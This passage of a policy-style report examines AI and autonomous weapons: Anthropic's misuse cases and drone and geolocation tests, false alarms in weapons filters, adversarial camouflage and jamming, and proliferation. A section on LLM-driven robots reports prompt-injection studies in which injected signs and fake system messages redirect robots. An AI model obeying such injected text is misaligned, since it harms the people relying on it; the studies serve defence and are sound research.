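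The researcher who worked on air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network and had connected the software to it. After the ban, the researcher would still have had the software and a working model, though perhaps a weaker one.

Nearly all the public information about the six cases comes from Anthropic. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report, but that the report gives no overall figures for misuse. The cases therefore can't show how common weapons work is among Claude's users. GNET sees signs of a larger pattern because two unrelated groups, in Yemen and Russia, used AI to make up for a shortage of specialists. But GNET relies on Anthropic's report, and two cases that Anthropic selected for being notable are weak evidence of a trend.

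Anthropic also has interests of its own, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants governments to maintain democracies' advantage in advanced chips. Evidence that China and Russia use AI for weapons helps it argue for keeping that advantage. But a company gains little by admitting that its product helped somebody build a rocket, which makes the basic facts more credible.

### Weapons software in a simulator

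Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the six cases, tested whether models could write working software for a small simulated drone. Each model read a brief, wrote flight code and launched the drone, which had imperfect sensors, into simulated wind. It then received the kind of information an engineer would have after a test flight, revised the code and tried again. The conditions varied randomly between launches, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one flight.

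The terminal guidance test began with the drone already in the air and a vehicle marked in the first camera image. The model's code then had to follow the vehicle and steer the drone into it. The code didn't have to choose a target, so the test measured guidance and not full autonomy. Anthropic ran five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches per model.

| Model | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | The same vehicle at road speed | All 540 launches |
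|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

These rates include the first launches of each trial, before the model had corrected its mistakes, so they may understate how good the finished software is. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83%, although its final code never missed.

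The scores fell sharply in harder settings. When the vehicle's colours blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it at all, on 8% of launches. No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

In another test, the drone had to drop weights on a target. A flight counted as successful if the median miss was no more than five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Against a stationary target, success rates ranged from 83% for Kimi K3 to nearly 100% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Against a target moving at about three metres per second, a jogging pace, Kimi K3 still succeeded on 53% of flights and Opus 5 on 76%. With a weaving target and gusts of wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and no other model exceeded 7%.

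The third test measured navigation with an unreliable GPS signal. When the signal disappeared near the end of the route, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres from the destination, and Kimi K3 more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly off course.

These results show clear differences between models, but they don't show how well the software would work on a real drone. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some tasks easier, and the drone had only one low-resolution camera, which made others harder. Anthropic considers the scores a lower bound because the models worked without internet access or human help. That is plausible for a team with good engineers and a place to test. But hardware can fail in ways that a simulator doesn't include, and the group in Yemen had simulated a flight before the test that appears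 to have failed.

The experiments also don't measure uplift because, unlike AISI's experiment on laboratory instructions, they had no group of people attempting the same tasks without AI. Such a comparison might find a large benefit for beginners and a small one for experienced drone builders. The benefit also depends on what a group can buy. Some drones already have a separate module that tracks a target, and a group that can buy one has less need for a model to write that software.

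*DroneBench*, an independent benchmark, suggests that Anthropic's general finding holds outside its own tests. Its four tasks cover much of the work of building a drone control system from scratch. Scores have risen steadily, and recent models succeed more than half the time.

### Finding and following people

An attacker with a guided weapon still needs to know where the target is, so Anthropic also tested whether models could work out people's locations from their online posts. In one test, the models had to guess where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without location data or a search tool.

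| Model or group | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr players in the Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

GeoGuessr is an online game in which people guess locations from street-level images. Its players saw different pictures and could look around the scene, so the comparison with people is only approximate. A typical error of 37 kilometres is also far too large to aim a weapon. The share of guesses within a kilometre is more worrying, because someone with many photographs of the same person needs accurate locations for only a few of them. The open-weight Kimi K3 was only 1.3 percentage points behind Opus 5 on this measure, although its median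 error was much larger.

Models could also locate people from their writing. Anthropic gave six models a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users, from a dataset published in 2010. At least one model placed 135 of them, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had named a street, a campus building or a similar place. Models located another 17 from slang, local sports teams or other regional clues, and Anthropic thinks 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

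Much of this information was always available to anyone willing to spend hours on it. In a test with invented social media accounts, the median sample contained about 37,000 words. An analyst would need around two and a half hours just to read that much, while Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. This speed could expose people whom nobody previously had time to investigate.

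Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, studied the next step in Drone-Bench, a benchmark based on its work with Anthropic. The aim is for a drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. The company divided this into five sub-tasks: build a map from video, work out the drone's position, fly between rooms, recognise the person from a photograph and keep following them. Its staff solved each one with help from coding agents, and their results became the baseline.

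Anthropic reports results for 15 models from three developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs. Its average performance reached the baseline on only three. On a real drone, it recognised and followed a person better than the baseline software, but it couldn't get from one room to another. Errors in its map led it to fly into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

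A mission can fail at any of its steps. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each of five sub-tasks would complete all five only 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. Fixing one weak step can therefore suddenly make the whole mission possible, which is why Anthropic expects rapid progress once models can build accurate maps. But the drones flew slowly through a single office with few people in it, so the results don't show how a model would do outdoors or in a crowd.

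Drone-Bench, the benchmark introduced in the post *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, is also dual-use. A defender of the project conceded this in the discussion under the post but argued that it was better to know what models can do.

### Why weapons filters raise so many false alarms

Anthropic responded to the weapons cases with new classifiers meant to detect and block dangerous requests. Even an accurate classifier has trouble with very rare events. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are about building weapons. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

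100 × 0.95 = 95 real cases

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests

Only 95 of about 10,095 flagged requests are harmful, fewer than one in a hundred. At five minutes each, checking them all would take a person about 840 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

The company could block everything the filter flags without checking it, but the false alarms wouldn't fall evenly on its customers. A question about drone steering will often look like weapons work, while a request for a soup recipe almost never will. If legitimate drone and rocket engineers sent 50,000 of the 10 million requests, and all the false alarms fell on them, the filter would block a fifth of their requests.

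Anthropic developed a filter with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect questions about building nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

The detection rate is almost the same as in the example, but the test was too small to show that false alarms are rare enough. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. Even a test with 1,000 prompts would have included only about 270 harmless ones. When no errors occur in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level:

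3 ÷ 270 ≈ 1.1%

At that rate, the filter would flag about 110,000 out of 10 million harmless requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take a test of around 3,000 harmless prompts in which the filter flagged none.

When Anthropic tried it on real conversations, the filter wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. If a second check like this kept 90% of the real cases in the example but only 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 harmless ones would remain, few enough for people to examine closely.

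Requests about nuclear weapons are easier to filter than requests about drones. Few civilians need to know how to design a warhead, and government experts could give Anthropic a list of warning signs. Much of the software in an attack drone has no such signs because it is ordinary drone software. Anthropic expects its new weapons classifiers to be imperfect for this reason.

Reviewing all of an account's requests together can partly make up for this. Suppose weapons developers disguise their requests so well that the filter catches only 5% of them. A project with 100 requests would produce five flags on average, whereas a typical customer with 100 harmless requests would produce 0.1. An account with five flags would stand out, although a busy drone engineer's account might too. The method fails if the developers spread their requests over many accounts, and it can't be used if they run an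 open-weight model on their own computers.

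## How autonomous weapons can be attacked or deceived

A drone that finds its own targets relies on cameras, navigation equipment and a trained model in place of a pilot, and an enemy can interfere with each of them.

| Part of the weapon | What an enemy can do | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Jam it, or send false commands if it is poorly protected | The owner loses control, or the enemy gains it |
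| Navigation | Block satellite signals or imitate them | A miss, a strike in the wrong place, or a capture |
| Sensors | Blind the camera or feed in false readings | A miss, or a weapon that stops working |
| Recognition model | Disguise a target, or make something else look like one | A miss or a wrong target |
| Software updates | Tamper with an update before the drones install it | Hidden behaviour in every drone at once |
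| Coordination between drones | Jam their messages, or send false ones from a captured drone | Several drones attack the same target, or a wrong one |

### Why jamming moves decisions on board

A remotely piloted drone needs radio to receive its pilot's commands. A jammer drowns out those commands by transmitting noise on the same frequency. If the antennas are similar and nothing is in the way, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal is

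J / S = (P_j / P_p) × (d_p / d_j)²

where P_j and P_p are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_j and d_p are their distances from the drone. When the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer 100 metres away, the last term is 100² = 10,000. The jammer can then match the pilot's signal with a ten-thousandth of the power. Its advantage grows as the drone approaches, so a jammer beside the target tends to break the link just before impact.

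Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. Valle reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that people in Ukraine still fly the drones by hand, but neural networks recognise objects and steer the final approach. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment similarly described, in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), drones that can complete an attack after Russian jamming has cut off the operator. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so Ukrainian forces had no control signal to jam.

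Armies can also defeat jamming while keeping a human in control, so jamming doesn't force them to adopt autonomous weapons. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed by radio. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable limits how far a drone can fly and may snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission.

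An enemy can also disrupt navigation by blocking satellite signals or replacing them with false ones. In Anthropic's simulator, every model's flight software coped badly with a false signal that drifted slowly. Better receivers can help. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attribute to upgraded satellite navigation. AI can also help drones and missiles navigate and correct their course under jamming, according to УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026). A drone that compares the ground with stored images, as the one in Zaporizhzhia apparently did, doesn't need a satellite signal, but snow, smoke or a burnt field can make the ground hard to recognise.

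Moving decisions on board therefore has a drawback. A pilot who notices that a "tank" is made of plywood, or that children have walked into view, can turn the drone away. A drone without a link has only its own sensors and model to rely on, and its owner can't call it back. With no radio link to attack, the enemy has more reason to try to deceive the camera.

### Hiding from the camera

Armies have long used paint, nets and decoys, which can deceive both people and software. Researchers have also developed adversarial examples aimed specifically at recognition models, such as printed patterns that cover part of a vehicle or a person's clothes.

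In one of the most informative outdoor tests, Du, Chen and colleagues calculated patterns to fool a car detector that they had full access to (*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, 2021). They first pasted the patterns into images, then printed them and filmed them with three real cars from above. The table shows how much the patterns reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present.

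| Place | Position of the pattern | Fall in edited images | Fall outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | On the roof | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street | On the ground around the car | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park | On the roof | 88% | 25% to 79% |

A fall in the detector's confidence doesn't necessarily hide the car. Suppose a detector reports anything that scores above 0.5, and an uncovered car scores 0.9. The detector still reports the car if the score falls by 25%, to 0.68, but not if it falls by 66%, to 0.31.

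The ground pattern did better than the roof pattern in edited images but worse outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disrupt a ground pattern, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. In the paper's own digital tests, a roof pattern cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%. However, a random pattern in the same position cut it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof rather than from the pattern's design.

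Other researchers have tried to hide people with patterned clothing. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern against one detector and tested it on eight. In digital tests, the target detector missed the wearer 93% of the time, and the other seven did so between 40% and 96% of the time. A second pattern, designed against a different detector, hid the wearer from one newer model only 14% of the time. The team also printed the first pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed one person wearing them outdoors from a drone, and reported that the pattern still worked as the distance and viewpoint changed.

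Bright, strange patterns may hide a soldier from software but make the soldier easier for people to see. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, therefore used only ordinary camouflage colours. On computer-generated people, its best pattern reduced a detector's accuracy score to 0.26, against 0.70 for a random pattern in the same colours. Recolouring the pattern largely removed the effect, so mud, faded dye or evening light might do the same. The paper does not claim that the pattern would work on real clothes.

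Tests described as "real-world" can differ greatly from battlefield conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns on 1:24 scale model cars. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that earlier methods of hiding road vehicles performed poorly outside simulation, partly because the images used to design them weren't realistic enough.

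These experiments show that a printed pattern can hide a vehicle or person from a detector outdoors, but not reliably, and that it may fail against a detector it wasn't designed to fool. None of them tested a weapon's own software. They also measured only hiding, which would make a weapon miss its target, and not how easily an enemy could make a civilian bus look like a tank.

### Drawing a drone in

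An attacker can also deceive a drone into coming close enough to be captured. Camera drones that follow a person often judge distance by the size of the box that their tracking software draws around that person, and they move closer if the box shrinks. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed an umbrella with a pattern that made the software draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approached the person holding it.

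The tests covered three commercial drones, with ten flights each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro came within nine metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, on 60% of flights. Two smaller drones, which normally follow at about two metres, crashed on 60% and 80% of flights. Ten flights give only a rough estimate, since six out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

The team reported a 100% success rate against trackers whose models they knew, but those tests were easier. For safety, someone carried the drone by hand instead of letting it fly, and some trials began within net-gun range. Only one of the umbrellas they tried on the commercial drones worked.

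The same trick could protect a person from a stalker's drone or help a criminal capture a police drone. It would be risky against a drone that explodes on contact, because it brings the drone closer. An enemy could still use it to draw such a drone away from a more valuable target.

### Robots that obey what they read

Some newer robots use a language model to decide what to do next, so text in their surroundings can work as a prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to hijack AI agents in tests of emergency drone landings, aerial tracking and driving, including some on a real robotic vehicle. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies the same problem in teams of robots and considers an attacker who changes the task before it reaches the robots.

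Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, measured how often injected text could send a simulated wheeled robot to a different zone from the one it was assigned. Dorzhiev tested five models with three types of injected text and ran each combination 100 times. One type openly told the robot to ignore its instructions, and the other two imitated the formatting of system messages.

| Model | Parameters | Open order | First imitation | Second imitation |
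|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

On average, the attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time, and larger models weren't consistently safer. The success rate against DeepSeek was 61%, which probably understates its weakness because 15 of the 39 failed attacks failed when the model's reply arrived too late. A filter stopped all the original attacks, but 10.2% of attempts with reworded text got through.

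Dorzhiev also fed DeepSeek false readings from a range sensor, and it acted on them in all 90 runs. In one version, the readings showed obstacles on every side except straight ahead, and the robot stopped although the way forward was clear. An attacker who could insert these readings could also have commanded the motors directly. But false readings would be harder to trace, since the robot's logs would show a sensible reaction to an obstacle.

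The five models are mostly small or old, and the current leading models resist prompt injection much better. But a weapon may have to use a small model because the model must run on the weapon's own computer, as in the drone swarm that the Russian team designed with Claude. Most current weapons that recognise targets by camera don't need a language model, and written orders would have no effect on a model that only labels images.

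### What a captured drone gives away

An enemy who recovers a drone can study its software, as Ukrainian officials did with the Zaporizhzhia drone, and test camouflage on its AI model. A captured drone may also contain the secret keys that drones use to check updates or recognise each other's messages. If all the drones share one key, a single capture can let the enemy send false messages to the whole group. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, since the owner can tell the others to ignore the captured one. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers on autonomous weapons, identifies storing and transmitting such keys as a difficulty, and points out that weapons software is often insecure because nobody included security in its specifications.

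A drone's manufacturer can sign each update file with a private key that never leaves its own computers, and the drone needs only the public key to check the signature. So capturing a drone doesn't help an enemy forge an update. But checking the signature doesn't detect tampering that happened before the file was signed.

### When a thousand drones share a weakness

Drones with the same model and similar cameras will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a disguise that deceives one could deceive a thousand. Soldiers are less likely to all be deceived, because they differ in eyesight, experience and caution.

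Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. The expected number of failures is 10 whether they fail independently or together, but the spread is very different. If r is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average, is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r] )

with n = 1,000 and p = 0.01.

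| How the drones fail | Average | Standard deviation | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (r = 0) | 10 | 3.1 | Usually between 4 and 16 failures |
| Partly together (r = 0.1) | 10 | 32 | Often few failures, occasionally a great many |
| All together (r = 1) | 10 | 99.5 | None on 99 missions out of 100, then all 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 increases the spread tenfold. An army can plan for about ten failures per mission by sending a few extra drones, but that doesn't protect it against a small chance of losing all of them, or of all of them attacking the wrong kind of vehicle. A long run of successful missions also provides little reassurance, since a shared failure with a 1% chance of occurring on each mission has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not appearing in the first 100.

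An intelligent enemy makes this worse because it can cause failures deliberately. If the enemy has a 20% chance of finding a weakness that stops the whole fleet, and uses it on the next mission, the expected loss rises from 10 drones to at least 200. Messages between drones could spread a failure further. Dorzhiev cites earlier work in which a single compromised robot passed unsafe behaviour to the rest of its fleet.

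The comparison with soldiers has limits, because soldiers can share bad intelligence or follow the same mistaken order. A shared model also has an advantage, because once engineers find and fix a flaw, they can update every drone, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one by one.

Using different models in different drones would reduce the spread. If the army divided the fleet into four groups whose models failed independently, the standard deviation would fall from 99.5 to about 50. But models trained on similar data often share weaknesses. The Fraunhofer patterns, for example, were designed against one detector but also reduced the accuracy of several related ones.

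### How designers can respond

A weapon can combine several kinds of sensor, such as an ordinary camera and a heat camera. Suppose two sensors each have a 10% chance of mistaking a bus for a tank and a 10% chance of missing a real tank, and that their errors are independent. If the weapon attacks only when both sensors detect a tank, the chance of attacking a bus falls to 1%, but the chance of missing a tank rises to 19%. This rule reduces the risk to civilians, but it also lets an enemy hide a tank by deceiving just one sensor. The sensors' errors may not be independent, however. The Fraunhofer paper also cites clothing that another group designed to fool heat cameras.

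Designers also need to test these defences against attackers who try to defeat them. Xie and colleagues tried their umbrella attack on PercepGuard, a program that checks for suspicious changes in a tracked object's box. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases when they designed the pattern without considering the defence, but in only 2.8% when they designed it to avoid detection.

Limiting where and when a weapon operates makes it easier to test under realistic conditions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a model can perform much worse in surroundings unlike those in its training or testing, such as when a system trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea encounters much less variety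 than a drone searching a city. A short time limit and a small area also reduce the harm that a deceived weapon can do, though they can't ensure that it chooses the right target.

Finally, designers can make a weapon break off its attack when its sensors disagree or it loses contact with its operator. This is usually the safest choice for bystanders, but it gives the enemy an easy way to stop the weapon. Onboard guidance was meant to keep jamming from stopping a drone, and a drone that turns back whenever it loses contact can still be stopped that way. Armies under heavy jamming therefore have a reason to let drones continue, even though nobody can correct them.

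### Why secrecy makes outside checking difficult

Outside researchers seldom have access to the models in real weapons, so they test public ones. Woo and Lee, for example, attacked a detector from 2018. A current military model might resist their pattern, or it might have worse flaws that outsiders have had no chance to find.

States have good reasons to keep some details secret. Xie and colleagues' patterns worked much less well on trackers they hadn't been designed for, so hiding a model makes deception harder. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking a manufacturer's claims. Cools and Maathuis note that countries may be reluctant to share details of autonomous weapons even with their allies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that certification procedures designed for conventional weapons offer little guidance on measuring weaknesses specific to AI.

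An army could give a few security-cleared outsiders access to the weapon's AI model and let them try to deceive it, without publishing the details. This would be most useful before the weapon is first used in battle, because an enemy who recovers one from the wreckage can run the same tests.

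## Will autonomous weapons spread, and to whom?

An enemy who recovers an autonomous drone can study its weaknesses, copy it or pass it to an ally. Weapons also spread through sales, gifts and home workshops. Proliferation, the spread of a weapon to more states, groups or individuals, was a central worry of the AI researchers who signed the 2015 open letter.

The Future of Life Institute letter predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Armies, rebels and criminals in much of the world carry the Kalashnikov, a Soviet-designed assault rifle, because it is cheap and simple. The signatories expected an arms race if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. All significant military powers would then be able to mass-produce them, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get them too.

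The argument has four premises:

1. The hardware is cheap, and shops sell it for civilian use.
2. Anyone who has the software can copy it at almost no cost.
3. Building the weapons takes no rare material or large plant that would give a programme away.
4. Armies and armed groups want them.

If all four are true, autonomous weapons should spread widely. So far, there is much stronger evidence that they will spread to most armies than to anyone who wants to hurt people and has the money to buy one.

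### Nuclear weapons, rifles and ordinary drones

Each of the usual comparisons fits autonomous drones in some ways and not in others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Kalashnikov rifles | Piloted drones | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | None | None |
| Source of parts | Specialised state plants | Arms factories | Mostly civilian suppliers | Mostly civilian suppliers |
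| Skill needed to use one | A large expert organisation | Very little | A trained pilot | People to prepare it, but no pilot |
| Effect of a new enemy disguise | None | Small | The pilot may see through it | The recognition model may need retraining |

The contrast with nuclear weapons supports the letter. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper by Paul O'Neill and two colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, considers the spread of autonomous weapons inevitable because the technology is so widely available. It points out that nuclear weapons are much harder to engineer, and that people who could build one are much rarer than programmers.

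Comparing autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs works for price and availability, but an autonomous weapon, unlike a rifle, has to recognise its target. Its targeting software may need updating when the terrain or the enemy's disguises change. However, a working program can be copied to any number of suitable drones, whereas every rifle has to be manufactured.

Ordinary drones are the closest comparison for autonomous weapons because the two share most of their parts, and ordinary drones have spread very quickly. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025 (The Guardian, *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount*,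 2026). The country's defence ministry counted 333 in 2025.

*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid adoption of drones in Myanmar to the supply of commercial parts, freely available knowledge, networks that share it, and improvised workshops. Software for autonomous targeting could spread in the same ways. But ACLED's figures cover drones of every kind, so they show how fast the aircraft spread but not how many can choose a target.

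### How well the premises hold

The hardware for autonomous drones is mostly cheap. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, uses small attack drones that cost about $300, and the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars. A good camera can cost more. O'Neill and colleagues note that effective imaging systems are typically very expensive, and that smoke, camouflage and shell fragments can defeat them. A cheap camera may be enough in daylight against an enemy who isn't hiding.

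The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to announce the 2015 letter, defends the software premise in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. He argues that once somebody adapts civilian drone software for killing, nobody can stop the code from spreading worldwide. Amateurs can certainly use basic image recognition. O'Neill and colleagues describe hobbyists who built cat flaps that stay locked when the camera detects a cat carrying prey. One of the hobbyists learned to program for the project.

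But a copied program is useful only if it recognises the new owner's targets. When the Islamic State group held the Iraqi city of Mosul, it would have needed software for just two types of tank, because the Iraqi army had no others there. O'Neill and colleagues thought in 2024 that small states and armed groups probably couldn't collect enough training data for more varied settings. AI models have since become able to write much of a drone's guidance software, which reduces the need for programmers, but they don't supply pictures of a particular enemy's vehicles.

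Some terrorist groups would accept much worse software than an army would. Fishman argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that an army worries about hitting the wrong target, wasting an expensive weapon and facing political consequences, and that these worries restrain terrorists less. A freely available model that can tell large vehicles from small ones, or sort people by clothing or skin colour, might be good enough for a group that attacks civilians. Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

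The third premise is more plausible for ten weapons than for ten thousand. A group can convert a few drones in a workshop, without a special plant that would reveal the work, and an inspector might not recognise an autonomous weapon even on handling one. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* points out that some Russian munitions may have an autonomous mode that their users don't switch on, so it is hard to verify whether the mode has been used. But a group that buys, converts and stores thousands of drones needs suppliers, space and people. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a non-state group could do this without leaving a noticeable trail.

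Demand for autonomous weapons is the least certain premise. O'Neill and colleagues use the term "adoption advantage" for what a buyer gains over its present weapons. To offer this advantage, an autonomous weapon should do a job at least as well as people or existing weapons, cost less, and be easy enough to develop and use that the effort doesn't cancel out the gain. Russian artillery shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. By early 2024 it could shell a target within five minutes of a drone spotting it, and much of that time was spent loading and aiming the gun and waiting for the shell to land. Automating the whole process would have protected the crews but made the strike little faster.

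Armies also resist change in peacetime. The military scholar Theo Farrell, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, argues that armies tend to improve what they already have instead of trying something new. War weakens this habit, and a group fighting for survival often has fewer established procedures to change.

### Three classes that spread at different speeds

RUSI's paper divides autonomous weapons into three classes because a hobby drone with added software poses a very different proliferation risk from a billion-dollar aircraft.

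| Class | What it includes | Likely users | Chance of spread | Effect if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Home-made weapons built from commercial parts and open software | Armed groups, criminals and weak armies | Very high | Small for a single weapon, larger in big numbers |
| Military off the shelf | Finished weapons that a manufacturer sells | Armies and larger armed groups with money | High | Greater, because the weapons are more robust |
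| Boutique | Complex systems such as uncrewed combat aircraft | A few rich states | Low for now | Very great, especially if they threaten nuclear forces |

Home-made weapons can spread as fast as people can download code and order parts. No government has to approve the transfer, and the user can improve the weapon after each failure. But these weapons are fragile, and a strong army already has better ways to hit most targets, so they appeal mainly to those who have no missiles or aircraft.

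Ready-made weapons spread through trade and alliances, so how fast they spread depends on their price and on who is willing to sell them. O'Neill and colleagues regard Iran as arguably the greatest risk because it backs armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. Israel, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also make such weapons, but pressure from the United States limits whom they sell to. Buyers also need people who can maintain the weapons and fit them into a larger plan. Armies can also capture weapons instead of buying them, and O'Neill and colleagues expect the war in Ukraine to speed up the spread as armies recover weapons and share them with others who copy them.

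Boutique weapons spread more like nuclear weapons. They can cost billions of dollars to develop, and the few governments that can build them want to keep the technology to themselves. O'Neill and colleagues expected them to take roughly another decade to develop and spread, unless a major war sped this up. The classes may also mix, as in China's Jiu Tian, a large aircraft that Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes as able to carry 100 autonomous drones. Many more states could build small drones like these than the few that could build the aircraft.

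### States that already have them

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, thinks warfare has entered an era of "precise mass", in which essentially any country can acquire large numbers of accurate weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he attributes this to AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of precision guidance, which is now about fifty years old.

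However, precise mass includes many weapons that aren't autonomous. O'Neill and colleagues describe several weapons that are closer to being autonomous, though the degree of autonomy is uncertain for most of them.

| Weapon | Maker's country | Reported users or buyers | What it does without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel | Azerbaijan, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey | Finds and attacks radar transmitters |
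| Blowfish A2 | China | United Arab Emirates | Reportedly finds targets and times its attack; the operator's role is unclear |
| Lancet | Russia | Russia | The maker claims it finds and hits targets; videos often show manual guidance |
| Kargu | Turkey | Forces in Libya | Disputed |
| Hunter 2S | United Arab Emirates | Its developer has shown it in a promotional video | Divides up targets that a person has selected |

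The Harpy is the best test of the letter's prediction that autonomous weapons will spread like Kalashnikovs, because it has been able to choose its own targets since the early 1990s. It has not spread that way, reaching six armies in about three decades, and O'Neill and colleagues name no non-state armed group among its users. Its manufacturer moved away from full autonomy with a later weapon, the Harop, which requires human control at all times. But the Harpy is expensive and has a narrow purpose, so its history is weak evidence of how home-made drones will spread.

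The strongest powers are moving toward autonomous weapons faster than others. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that major military powers had committed to making these weapons a core part of their forces. In *The Drivers and Constraints to the Proliferation of Autonomous Military AI Systems* (2024), Stratfor expected powers that can test such systems in war zones to lead, and poorer countries' use of them to be limited at first. Ukraine partly fits this forecast, since the war has given it one of the best testing grounds, though its means are limited.

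Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers in the reported Ukrainian test of 2024 and the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Both accounts remain open to doubt. Even if both are right, the drones belonged to two countries at war, not to a terrorist group that had bought them on the black market.

### Why armed groups still rely on pilots

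No armed group is confirmed to have used a drone that chose its own target. The closest candidate is the disputed use of Kargu drones in Libya. Russell, citing the UN, writes that non-state forces there received the drones. The group in Yemen that used Claude was writing guidance software for rockets and missiles, which is a different task from choosing a target.

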